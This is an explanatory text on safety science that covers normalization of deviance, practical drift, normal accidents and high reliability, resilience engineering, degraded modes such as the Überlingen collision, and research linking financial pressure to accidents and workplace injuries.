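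Vaughan found that managers had largely followed NASA's safety rules, contrary to a common explanation that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. NASA's procedures called for engineering data to support a recommendation, and the engineers had a worry they could not yet prove. She also traced the decision to the competition NASA faced, its internal structure and its regulators, which affected who received information and how they interpreted it. Schedule pressure still mattered in her account, because it influenced what people had come to regard as an acceptable risk.

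Engineers routinely accept anomalies, usually after good analysis, and most of those anomalies never hurt anyone. The case for accepting the O-ring anomaly was weak because a record of safe flights at 53°F and above gave little information about a launch below freezing. To detect normalization before an accident, someone therefore has to check whether the evidence for accepting an anomaly covers the conditions ahead, not just whether people have grown used to it.

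### Practical drift

Organizations can lose their safety margin even without financial pressure. On April 14, 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing all 26 people on board. The aircraft belonged to the same operation, and a radar plane was in the air to keep track of them. Scott Snook, an army officer who studied the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000), found no single failure that explained it. He attributed it to practical drift, in which everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure.

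The operation's planners had written rules to coordinate the units, but over nearly three years each unit adjusted them to suit its own work. Fighters were supposed to sweep the no-fly zone before anyone else entered, but the helicopters routinely went in first. The helicopter crews also stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters and used an identification code meant for flights outside the zone. These departures from the rules did no harm while the units had little to do with one another.

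On the day of the accident, the units suddenly depended on one another, and each expected the others to be following the original rules. The fighter pilots believed that no friendly aircraft could be ahead of them, got no proper reply to their electronic query, and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters.

Snook warned that if an organization responds to such an accident with stricter rules, people will begin adjusting them again, because rules written for the worst case fit ordinary days poorly. He also adds a danger to Rasmussen's account, which is that units may have so little contact during a quiet period that nobody discovers how far their practices have moved apart.

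### Are some accidents inevitable?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that for certain technologies, good management could not prevent every accident. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room seemed to show that it had closed. The operators misread what was happening, so they cut back the emergency cooling water.

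Perrow classified systems by complexity and coupling. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to stop. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff have time to sort out a mix-up between two departments. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures will sooner or later combine in an unexpected way, and the operators will not have time to work out what is happening. Perrow called the result a system accident, or normal accident. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds new interactions.

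Perrow also saw a conflict in how such a system must be run. Front-line staff need the freedom to investigate and improvise because the system is complex, but its tight coupling requires strict central control. He doubted that an organization could provide both.

From the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations that seemed to keep their safety margin. They looked at US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, and called them high-reliability organizations. On a carrier, senior officers normally make the decisions, but during flight operations even a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt a landing. The crews train constantly, report their own mistakes and check one another's work. In Cook and Rasmussen's terms, such organizations keep their agreed limit nearly fixed,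 and their members share an accurate picture of how close to it they are working.

It is hard to say what would prove either side wrong. Perrow's theory would be in trouble if complex, tightly coupled systems ran for long enough without a system accident. If such accidents happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in n years is

e^(−rn)

The chance of seeing no accidents falls to 5% when rn, the yearly accident rate times the number of years, is about 3. Thirty years without an accident at a single plant are therefore good evidence only against rates above about one accident in 10 years. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 years, researchers would need about 3,000 accident-free years of operation, added up across many similar plants. Perrow's theory doesn't specify a rate, so its defenders can always reply that the accident hasn't happened yet.

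The opposing theory would be weakened if organizations with all the recommended practices had system accidents as often as others. Its supporters can reply that an organization had lost its high reliability shortly before the accident. But if they use the accident as evidence of that loss, "high reliability" only means a good safety record. In a fair test, researchers would rate each system's complexity, coupling and practices before seeing its accident record. Even these ratings are difficult to make. Turner and the psychologist Nick Pidgeon, in a 1997 edition of Turner's book, found complexity and coupling hard to use in analysis and probably not independent of each other.

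The political scientist Scott Sagan came closer to a test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which examined how the US military handled nuclear weapons. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what was later thought to have been a bear climbing the fence, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the linked alarm sound the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway. The alarm system, meant to improve safety, had created the danger, as Perrow would predict. Sagan found enough close calls to favor Perrow's side, but the other side can count it as a success that there had been no accidental nuclear detonation.

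The dispute has narrowed somewhat. Perrow wrote in 2004 that organizational and cultural factors cause the vast majority of disasters and that only a few are system accidents. High-reliability practices could then reduce most disasters, even if he is right that system accidents are inevitable. Haavik (2021) notes in *Debates and politics in safety science* that the core arguments have hardly changed, and that critics doubt whether the two schools define their concepts well enough to differ in substance. For someone running a dangerous plant, how often system accidents happen matters more than whether they are inevitable, and the theories do little to help estimate that frequency.

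### Resilience engineering

In the early 2000s a group including Hollnagel, Leveson and David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, began to study how organizations cope with surprises. Their approach, resilience engineering, starts from the observation that written procedures never fit every situation, so staff constantly adjust their work. These adjustments usually keep things running but occasionally contribute to an accident. Hollnagel later called the traditional effort to make fewer things go wrong Safety-I, and the effort to make more things go right Safety-II.

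He identified four abilities that a resilient organization needs: responding, monitoring, learning and anticipating. If flu hits the bus company, the depot manager must already know which routes to drop and have the authority to drop them. Someone must keep track of sick leave and missed inspections. The staff must study the weeks in which they coped as well as the week of a crash, and consider what they would do if a mechanic also quit. The abilities depend on one another, since monitoring is of little use to a manager who has no spare drivers to call.

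Every organization has limited resources and can handle only a certain range of events. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls an organization brittle if its performance collapses quickly when events go beyond that range. Graceful extensibility, the opposite of brittleness, is the ability to stretch beyond the range by finding new resources, partners and priorities. An emergency department does this after a mass casualty event when it changes how it sorts patients and borrows staff from other units.

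Woods argues that organizations are usually more brittle than the people in charge believe, because front-line staff see bottlenecks coming and quietly work around them. Doing so takes spare time and people, but the better staff are at it, the more wasteful that safety margin looks to managers, who see good results and may cut the margin to save money.

In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat describe three ways adaptation breaks down, with examples from firefighting and crisis management. Woods pairs each type of breakdown with a skill that offsets it.

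| Breakdown | What happens | Example at the bus company | Offsetting skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausted capacity | Staff make up for growing trouble until they have nothing left, then performance collapses | Drivers cover for sick colleagues until they are ill themselves | Anticipating bottlenecks |
| Working at cross-purposes | Each group meets its own goals and makes other groups' work harder | The timetable office adds buses at the hour when mechanics need them | Coordinating across groups and levels |
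| Outdated assumptions | People keep using what worked before, despite evidence that conditions have changed | Managers trust a maintenance plan made for newer buses | Revising plans before a failure |

Exhausted capacity is the hardest of these to detect, because output can look normal until shortly before the collapse. A manager who checks only whether the buses are running will get no warning. Woods illustrates outdated assumptions with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Before the accident, NASA staff under pressure to keep flying discounted signs that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits.

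### A hospital with no free beds

Cook and Rasmussen describe a large American hospital where these breakdowns occurred together. They took the phrase "going solid" from nuclear operators. A steam boiler normally holds both water and steam, and the steam cushions changes in pressure. A boiler that fills completely with water has "gone solid" and becomes hazardous and hard to control. Free beds give a hospital a similar cushion.

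The case involved four patients. In order of cause, this is what happened:

1. Patient D, on a regular ward, was ready to go home but was waiting for a relative to collect him.
2. Patient C was well enough to leave intensive care but needed a ward bed, and D was still in it.
3. Patient B should have gone straight from surgery to intensive care. Because C was still there, B went to the recovery room.
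4. Patient A's operation was nearly over. The nurse called the recovery room, which was full, and staff there put the transfer on hold.

One relative's late arrival was therefore helping to keep an operating room occupied. In a hospital with free beds, C would have moved to another ward bed while D waited for his ride, and the delay would not have affected the operating room.

A simple calculation shows why the change can be so sudden. Suppose that each unit is full with probability p, independently of the others, and that a delay passes to another unit only if that unit is full. In a long chain, the average number of further units that one delay affects is

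p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

If units are full half the time, a delay affects one other unit on average. At 80% it affects four, at 90% nine and at 95% nineteen. These figures are illustrative, because no hospital has a chain that long and real units tend to fill up together. But they show that a few free beds protect a nearly full hospital far more than they would a half-empty one.

The hospital's beds had been full for several weeks. Managers began to match each new surgical patient with someone they expected to discharge, and created a nursing post to control all the beds. Senior managers took part in minute-to-minute decisions about transfers and when surgery could start. These measures used the remaining beds more efficiently, but they also made each operation depend on a particular patient being discharged on time. The hospital stayed full for about five weeks.

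In another case, surgeons canceled an operation after the patient was already under anesthesia. They had expected an intensive care bed to become free, but the patient in it got worse and had to stay. Starting operations before a bed was free had become routine because one was usually available in time.

Staff also protected their own units. Some overstated how sick their patients were to get more nurses, or falsely reported that an empty bed was being cleaned. Others, to hold a bed for a planned operation, kept a patient in intensive care longer than necessary. *Colliding Dilemmas*, by Stephens, Woods and colleagues, studies this kind of conflict, in which a strategy that helps one hospital unit interferes with another's. Hiding a bed makes sense for a ward that may need it tonight, but it keeps the hospital full and misleads managers about how much room they have.

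There was also a financial reason to stay solid, since a full hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients. Its accounts may therefore improve as its safety margin disappears. Cook and Rasmussen do not report more deaths or injuries in those five weeks. Their argument that going solid makes accidents more likely and harder to foresee is plausible, but it is based on a handful of cases and a model. They noted in 2005 that few researchers had studied the problem, and they asked for measures that could detect when a hospital goes solid.

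### Can anyone measure resilience before an accident?

If people call an organization resilient only because it survived a crisis, its resilience cannot explain why it survived. To be useful, resilience has to be something that observers can measure before a crisis and use to predict how the organization will fare. Theories of safety culture face a similar difficulty. Silbey (2009) observes that since the 1990s a broken safety culture has become a familiar explanation for accidents, while sociologists who study disasters tend to be skeptical of the idea.

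Cooper (2022), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, denies that the school has achieved this. He finds no peer-reviewed evidence that its ideas have affected occupational health and safety, and considers its practical methods Safety-I methods under a new name. He also argues that resilience is only a by-product of other things, and so not a property of a system.

Reviews of the research partly support the charge about evidence. *A systematic literature review of resilience engineering* (2015) covers 237 studies from 2006 to 2014, on topics such as theory, ways to identify and classify resilience, and tools for safety managers. But in 2020 researchers were still looking for a common definition and for quantitative measures that would let organizations compare themselves. *Organizational resilience in healthcare*, by Ignatowicz, Tarrant and colleagues, reviews the different ways in which empirical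 studies measure resilience. Researchers can't combine the results of studies that measure different things.

In *What Is Resilience and How Can It Be Nurtured?*, Barasa, Mbau and Gilson (2018) reviewed empirical studies from health care and other sectors. A common theme was that resilience emerges from how an organization's parts interact and depends partly on planning for crises. This is close to Cooper's idea of resilience as a by-product, but it does not support his conclusion. A traffic jam also results from many separate decisions, and anyone can measure its length. The harder problem for the school is to say what it would measure.

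Woods proposes measuring the risk of saturation, which compares the capacity an organization has left with what it will need for current and coming demands. Without waiting for a disaster, a hospital can count its free beds and the nurses it could call in, and the bus company can count its spare drivers and overdue inspections. Woods also points to companies that run large computer systems and use small failures, even in important periods, to find out which skills and tools help them recover. Afterward, their engineers review what happened without assigning blame. The companies learn about the boundary this way with much less harm than an accident would cause.

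Defenders could add that Cooper sets the wrong test. Occupational injuries are mostly falls, cuts and strains, whereas resilience engineering is mainly about surprises that could overwhelm a whole organization. Such surprises are too rare for a company to count before and after it adopts a new method, so it is reasonable to expect weak evidence about disasters. But canceled operations, overdue repairs and recovery times can be measured often enough to compare, so rarity does not excuse a lack of evidence about them.

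Saturation is a good candidate because evidence could disprove it. Researchers could rank hospitals by spare capacity at the start of a winter and see whether those with the least had more serious incidents when similar numbers of patients arrived. They would have to check the reported figures, because wards hide beds. A positive result would support only the explanation based on exhausted capacity. An organization with plenty of spare staff can still have departments that work at cross-purposes or managers who trust an outdated plan, and nobody has an equally simple way to measure those problems.

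## What happens when an organization keeps working after part of its system has failed?

Usually nothing bad happens, which is why organizations so often keep working after a partial failure. Air traffic controllers, train crews and nurses routinely cope with broken equipment and missing colleagues, and few of their improvised fixes hurt anyone. Accident investigations and hospital statistics suggest that the danger depends on how much work the organization keeps taking on, whether its staff know what protection they have lost, and how long the organization operates this way.

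### Making do

*A Comparison of the Role of Degraded Modes of Operation* (Johnson and Shea, 2007) examined four accidents in rail and air traffic control and found a culture of "making do". The workarounds that staff develop over time undermine safety. Suppose the sensor on a bus's rear door breaks, and the driver starts checking the door in the mirror instead. A month later, new drivers learn the mirror check as the normal procedure, and nobody orders a new sensor.

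*Scaring Engineers with Degraded Modes*, by Johnson and Kilner, draws on visits to air traffic control centers across Europe, where researchers interviewed controllers, engineers and managers and watched engineering teams at work. Several controllers said they would handle fewer planes if a backup system failed, even with the main system working normally, because they had lost a layer of defense. Others worked under pressure to keep traffic flowing. Some centers had a list of the minimum equipment they needed, but managers could waive such rules. Most European countries had no formal link between the state of the equipment and the amount of traffic, and relied on the judgment of experienced managers.

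Some software makes a degraded mode hard to notice. When a component fails, the program switches to a spare and may not alert anyone. The controllers see no change and the engineers may not know that anything needs repair, so the failure becomes a latent condition that leaves the controllers without a backup.

Risk assessments rarely cover these situations. Organizations usually assess risk when they buy or upgrade a system, and Johnson notes that they consider few combinations of failures in different parts of an organization. There are too many combinations to study them all. A control center with 20 systems, each either working or broken, has 190 possible pairs of failures and more than a million possible states. A workshop with Johnson and Kilner showed that many assessments at one large European center took place at the wrong time and did not consider the effect on controllers, although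 engineers there had believed that the assessments covered most of the hazards.

Johnson and Kilner recommend quick checks that engineers can do during everyday work, such as short forms and memory aids adapted from the US Army. Engineers liked the idea, but it is not known whether the checks prevent accidents.

A quick check also has to fit the time available. In one case Johnson describes, an alarm at 14:25 showed that a control center's power supply was running on batteries, with 13 minutes left. The technician could not reach the head of department. With six minutes left, he switched the power to a second unit and bypassed the first, which removed the equipment that kept the voltage steady. Within minutes, three-quarters of the radar displays and half of the flight data displays had failed. At 14:45 the supervisor closed the airspace.

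### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a cargo plane over Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. All 71 people on the two planes died. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* lists 60 passengers and nine crew on the airliner, a Tupolev, and two pilots on the cargo plane, a Boeing. The Swiss company Skyguide was guiding both planes from its control center in Zurich. The main account of the accident is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. The times below are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

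For years, Zurich had only one controller at work for much of the night. The night shift had once had three controllers, two at their desks and one on a break. On quiet nights, the third began to take a longer break. When staff shortages reduced the shift to two, the long breaks continued, leaving one controller in the room. No written rule allowed this, but managers knew about it and tolerated it. Skyguide was short of staff because it had trouble recruiting and keeping controllers, not because it was trying to cut costs.

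Zurich had a written daytime procedure for a controller working alone. It required a supervisor to check on the controller frequently and help to be available from another desk. At night, the lone controller was also the acting supervisor, and the only colleague who could help was resting in a lounge out of earshot.

That night technicians were changing how the center divided its upper airspace, a job of about six hours. At 21:13 they switched the controller's workstation to a fallback mode. The radar still worked, but it no longer automatically matched new planes with their flight plans or displayed a warning when two planes were on course to come too close. That warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. After 21:23 the direct phone lines to neighboring control centers were off too.

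At about 21:15 the second controller went to rest, and one of the two assistants left ten minutes later. Neither controller knew that a delayed Airbus would soon need guidance to Friedrichshafen airport. The center's manual required a controller to give such an approach undivided attention.

The remaining controller now had to move between two workstations, which used different radio frequencies and showed maps at different scales. He tried to phone Friedrichshafen, but the backup phone system had a fault. An assistant found him another number, which did not work either. Meanwhile, at 21:29:50, the Boeing reached 36,000 feet. The Tupolev's crew called 21 seconds later and reported the same altitude. The planes were still 64 nautical miles (119 km) apart, but they were approaching each other at a right angle, and the controller did not notice.

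Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, got an alert from their own warning system at 21:33:24 and tried to phone Zurich eleven times. The phone lines came back at 21:34:37, and the phone in Zurich began to ring. The controller there did not answer, very probably because nobody had told him that the lines were working again.

At 21:34:49, 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the planes' onboard collision avoidance systems issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both planes descended, because the Boeing's pilots followed their system while the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, although the copilot questioned this twice. An alarm in Zurich sounded once, 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody heard it. The controller saw the Tupolev descending, thought he had solved the problem, and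 went back to handling the Airbus.

The BFU found that international rules did not state clearly enough that pilots must follow the onboard system over a controller. It also concluded that the controller's late instruction would have prevented the collision if the onboard systems had not reacted. Perrow warned about this kind of interaction between safety devices, though clear rules would probably have prevented it.

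### Who knew what

Someone at Zurich knew about almost every weakness in the system that night, but nobody knew about all of them.

| Who | What they knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Controller on duty | Technicians were working, and planes needed wider spacing | The visual warning was off, and two people in the room could have helped him |
| Controller on a break | Technical work was planned | The Airbus was coming |
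| Technicians and system managers | Which systems they would switch off | Nobody had added other protection |
| Skyguide's risk manager | Nothing about the work | The work was taking place |
| Controllers in Karlsruhe | The two planes were on a collision course | Zurich had switched off its phone lines |

A system manager and a technical expert could have helped the controller, but he took them for ordinary technicians because nobody had explained their roles to him.

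Skyguide had issued written instructions about the work, but neither controller had read them. The BFU thinks this made little difference. A memo said that controllers would work in fallback mode, but it did not explain that they would lose the visual warning, and it did not mention the phone lines. The departing supervisor mentioned the work only in general terms because he thought the system manager would explain the rest.

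The controller refused when a technician first asked to switch off the phones, because he needed them. A few minutes later the departing system manager asked again, saying the lines would be back in about 15 minutes and the backup system was available. The controller agreed. Each request seemed reasonable to him on its own, but nobody was responsible for keeping track of everything he had given up.

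### The warnings Zurich had

In May 2001 the same controller was working alone when two planes came too close. Swiss investigators attributed this partly to his misjudging the distance, and noted that no second controller was there to catch the mistake. The company held a 30-minute meeting with him and kept no record of it. It then added a distance scale to the radar screens, which addressed the misjudgment but not the staffing. On the night of the collision, he was also working without that scale.

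The BFU also reports two near misses at Zurich under the daytime procedure for working alone. Swiss investigators and the aviation regulator raised concerns, but Zurich's managers replied that the practice was common in other countries. Nobody carried out an objective risk assessment, and the two sides were still discussing the procedure when the planes collided.

Other sources of warning had weakened. Some controllers avoided the internal incident-reporting system because they feared punishment. Controllers had one refresher course a year instead of two because of the staff shortage, and they did not regularly practice working in fallback mode. Skyguide later accepted that it had not run its training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

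After the accident, the BFU recommended that at least two controllers be on active duty at all times. Johnson considers this incomplete in his *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for Eurocontrol. Extra controllers with little to do on a quiet night can become bored and inattentive, so he would match staffing to the hardest situation managers can plausibly expect. He also wants managers to consider the loss of radar functions and phones together, because one maintenance job took away both. Skyguide's safety policy already called for assessing such changes, but the company's risk manager never heard about this one.

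Johnson's review concedes that nobody can prove an assessment would have found the danger. But much simpler measures would probably have helped, such as telling the controller that the visual warning was off, or asking his colleague to stay in the room until the technicians had finished.

Nine months before Überlingen, an airliner taking off in fog at Milan's Linate airport hit a small jet that had strayed onto the runway, and 118 people died. Johnson and Kilner report that the airport had long delayed replacing its ground radar and runway lighting, and had not maintained its signs properly. Linate's equipment had deteriorated over a long period, but Zurich's had been in a degraded mode for only 22 minutes before the Überlingen collision. A short period in degraded mode can therefore be as deadly as a long one, especially if other defenses, such as Zurich's night staffing, are already weak.

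### Measured effects in hospitals

Like Turner's cases, Überlingen and Linate cannot show how much degraded operation raises the risk. Hospital records give a better idea, because researchers can compare patients treated during a disruption with patients treated in normal times.

When criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand money to unlock them, in what is called a ransomware attack, staff may have to go back to paper records and carry test results by hand. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), the health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay matched attacks on US hospitals from 2016 to 2021 with records from Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. Hospitals treated about 17% to 25% fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, deaths rose from roughly 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. The researchers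 estimate that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over those years.

The study focused on patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began, because the attack could not have affected who was admitted before it started. Patients admitted during an attack may be sicker or healthier than usual, since the hospital may send ambulances elsewhere and postpone operations. But the estimate depends on a small number of extra deaths, leaves out patients without Medicare, and does not count people harmed by a longer ambulance ride. Insurance records also cannot show which workaround failed.

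The COVID-19 pandemic put hospitals under strain for much longer. Weiner-Lastinger and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compared infections that patients caught in hospitals in 2020 with those in 2019. For each period, they divided the number of infections by the number a statistical model predicted for similar hospitals. In the last three months of 2020, this ratio was 47% higher than a year earlier for bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in a large vein). The ratios for serious complications in patients on ventilators and urinary infections from catheters were up 45% and 19%. CDC figures for 2021 show further increases of 7%, 12% and 5% over 2020.

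Nurses prevent many of these infections through routine steps, such as cleaning a line and checking every day whether the patient still needs it. Overworked staff could easily skip some of those steps. But COVID-19 patients were often very ill and needed lines and ventilators for longer, which would raise the number of infections even in a fully staffed hospital. Some hospitals also stopped reporting for part of 2020. Infections with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhea, did not increase, perhaps because staff washed their hands more and used more protective equipment. The data fit the idea that strain weakens routine precautions, but they cannot show how much of the increase was due to strain.

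### Cutting output to stay safe

An organization in a degraded mode can also shed load, which means deliberately cutting output so that it can run its remaining capacity safely. Edwards and Lee, in *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations*, use a definition of graceful degradation in air traffic control that includes load shedding. It requires the system to remain safe after a failure until demand has fallen to a level that the reduced system can handle.

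Reducing traffic takes time, because planes already in the air have to land. A control center therefore needs enough safety margin to handle those planes until they do. Edwards and Lee point out that automation can use up this margin. If software lets each controller handle more planes than a person could manage alone, a software failure leaves the controller with too many.

Load shedding also brings immediate complaints. In 2008, at the busiest time of the year, a faulty network card at Dublin Airport removed the identity and type of planes from controllers' radar screens. The authorities restricted traffic. Michael O'Leary, the head of the airline Ryanair, said controllers should be able to handle 25 arrivals and departures an hour. If managers have agreed in advance when to cut traffic, a supervisor does not have to win that argument during the failure.

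The United States tried load shedding on a national scale in 1981. About 13,000 air traffic controllers went on strike on August 3, and two days later President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, about 70% of the workforce. Supervisors, non-striking controllers and military controllers took over. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the system, told airlines to cut about half their peak-hour flights at 22 major airports. It also spaced planes farther apart and held flights on the ground until there was room for them.

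Cutting traffic reduces the danger of collision more than it reduces the number of flights. With n planes in the same airspace, the number of pairs that could collide is

n(n − 1) / 2

Halving the traffic from 40 planes to 20 cuts the number of pairs that could conflict from 780 to 190, or by about three-quarters. If a third of the controllers remain to handle half of the planes, each has 50% more planes to guide but about a quarter fewer possible conflicts to watch for. The number of pairs is only a rough guide to workload, because every plane needs some attention even when no other is near.

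The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, examined the system that autumn. Its special investigation report of December 1981 found that the FAA was operating the reduced system safely. But the remaining controllers were working long weeks, and the NTSB wanted the FAA to detect fatigue and stress early and relieve them.

The NTSB's finding covers only a few months. Midair collisions, like Perrow's system accidents, are too rare for such a short record to prove much. Near misses are more common, but counting them depends partly on tired controllers reporting their own mistakes.

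### What separates the outcomes

| Case | Did the organization cut output? | Did staff know what they had lost? | How long did it last? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich, 2002 | No, but traffic was light | Only in part | 22 minutes for equipment, years for night staffing | 71 deaths |
| Hospitals hit by ransomware | Yes, for new patients | Yes, in general | Days to weeks | More deaths among patients already there |
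| Hospitals in the pandemic | Partly, by postponing operations | Yes, in general | About two years | More infections of several kinds |
| US air traffic control, 1981 | Yes, before takeoff | Yes | Years | Judged safe in the first months, with a risk of fatigue |

These cases differ in many other ways, so the comparison can only suggest explanations. It suggests that the results depend on the amount of work relative to the remaining capacity, not on the amount of output alone. The Zurich controller was responsible for only three planes, but that was too much for one person with two workstations, no visual warning and no working phone.

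How much load shedding helps also depends on which work an organization can stop. The FAA could prevent midair collisions by keeping planes on the ground. A hospital can turn away new patients, but it cannot pause intensive care. Load shedding probably also helps hospitals less because most of their work grows in proportion to the number of patients, while possible conflicts between planes grow faster than traffic.

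Declaring a degraded mode means telling everyone affected what is missing and what they should do differently. In 1981 the loss of most of the controllers was obvious, and the FAA changed the rules nationwide. At Zurich, the controller knew about the maintenance but not about its most important effect, so he had no reason to call his colleague back. A declaration does not replace lost capacity, however, and more patients die in hospitals hit by ransomware even though the staff know their computers are down.

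The effect of time is less clear. A sudden failure leaves little time to cut output, as at the center with 13 minutes of battery power. A longer one gives managers time to adjust, but staff may also get used to the situation or become exhausted. The FAA cut traffic within days, but training a new controller takes years. It had to restore flights slowly enough that each new group of controllers could relieve the tired ones and not just handle the extra traffic.

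## Do budget cuts and financial distress lead to more accidents?

Organizations that are short of money tend to have more accidents and injuries, although most studies find a modest difference, often between 5% and 15%. Proving that the shortage is the cause is harder. Years of losses preceded the accident at Bhopal, but many companies lose money without a disaster, and a badly run company may be both unprofitable and unsafe. Researchers have therefore compared large numbers of airlines, factories and hospitals. They disagree most about what happens after an investor buys a company with borrowed money.

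### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines suit this research because their accidents are hard to conceal. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs but before interest and taxes. She used the earlier year because a crash costs money, so low profits in the same year could be a result of the accident rather than a cause. She also controlled for flight length, foreign routes, Alaskan weather and the steady improvement of aviation over time.

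When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, its expected accident rate was 7.4% lower, at 3.17 rather than 3.42 accidents per million departures. If profits made no difference, chance would still produce an effect this large about 7% of the time. But the estimate became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in better and worse years. This is evidence that the link doesn't arise simply because some airlines have managers who are bad at both profits and safety.

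Detecting an effect this size takes a lot of data. The average airline in the sample had 1.35 accidents a year, so a 7.4% reduction prevents about one accident in ten years. Chance alone makes the ten-year total vary by about √13.5, or 3.7 accidents, in either direction. Earlier studies, which covered fewer years and only the largest domestic airlines, found little connection between finances and accidents, but they were too small to rule one out.

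Rose's results for subgroups of airlines have the same weakness. Among small airlines, a profit margin one percentage point lower was associated with 2% to 3% more accidents, while among the largest she found no clear effect. The data are not enough to be certain that the two groups differ. If they do, the reason may be that large airlines can borrow more easily in a bad year, or that government inspectors watch them more closely.

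She also studied incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. From 1981 to 1986, small airlines reported 4% to 8% more incidents for each percentage point of lost margin, but among large airlines the more profitable ones reported more. Incidents are recorded only if someone reports them, so the more profitable large airlines may have reported a larger share of theirs. If struggling airlines report a smaller share, the true effect among small airlines is larger than the measured one.

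A later study conflicts with the view that the airlines in the worst financial trouble are the most dangerous. According to Brigham Young University, its researcher Peter Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline was above or below its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. This may be because an airline just short of its goal can still reach it with small savings, while one far below cannot.

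In *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, Stamolampros (2022) found that monthly accidents and incidents across the US airline industry rose with fuel prices, short-term interest rates and stock market volatility. He tested managers' decisions and employee morale as explanations, using health and safety violations as a proxy for the first and online employee reviews for the second. The results favored managers' decisions. However, both proxies are indirect, and industry totals cannot show whether the airlines under the most pressure were the ones that had the accidents and incidents.

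*Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (2024) covers 372 airlines internationally. Concordia University's *Air accidents are more common among unprofitable and poorly managed airlines* (2024) states its main finding in its title. Because poor management can cause both losses and accidents, Rose's comparison of each airline with itself is still important evidence that finances have a separate effect on accidents.

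Economic pressure on the whole industry has not always made flying more dangerous. Rose found no rise in accident risk after 1978, when the US government stopped regulating fares and routes and competition increased, although many people had expected safety to suffer. Stamolampros cites a 1997 study that also found no significant effect from deregulation. Rose also found no rise after the 1981 controllers' strike, which supports the early judgment that the reduced air traffic control system was safe.

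### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

Workplace injuries are far more common than plane crashes, so researchers can measure smaller effects. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from 25,380 US workplaces with the financial accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, excluding banks and utilities, from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by about 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year, and injuries that caused at least one missed day of work rose by 6.5%. Past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, which makes it less likely that injuries drove companies into debt.

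The results for cash were weaker. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They therefore looked for events that changed companies' finances for reasons unrelated to safety, and found three:

- A 2004 law briefly let US companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit dried up, which hurt companies whose loans happened to fall due.
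- Oil prices rose and fell sharply, changing how much cash oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

In all three cases, injury rates fell when companies gained cash or rose when they lost it, compared with similar workplaces the event had not affected. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduces injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%.

Each comparison has a flaw. Injury trends in the two groups already differed before the credit crisis. The oil comparison covers only 19 oil companies. For the tax law, the earlier trends matched well, but the effect was statistically clear in only one of two models when the researchers compared workplaces only within the same industry. Still, the three events affected mostly different companies, so one hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results.

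In 2003, however, Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small and that a company can cut safety spending, and have more injuries, without breaking a rule. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) supports Cohn and Wardlaw. It finds that workplace safety got worse after companies broke a condition of their loans, which gives lenders the power to press for cost cuts.

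### Just reaching the target

Companies that are not in distress can still be under financial pressure. Stock analysts forecast the profits of listed companies, and a company's share price can fall a lot if it misses the forecast even slightly. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met or just beat the forecast with those that missed it or beat it comfortably. The sample covered 868 companies and 35,350 yearly workplace records, according to *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (MEC&F Expert Engineers, 2017). Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in the companies that met or just beat the forecast.

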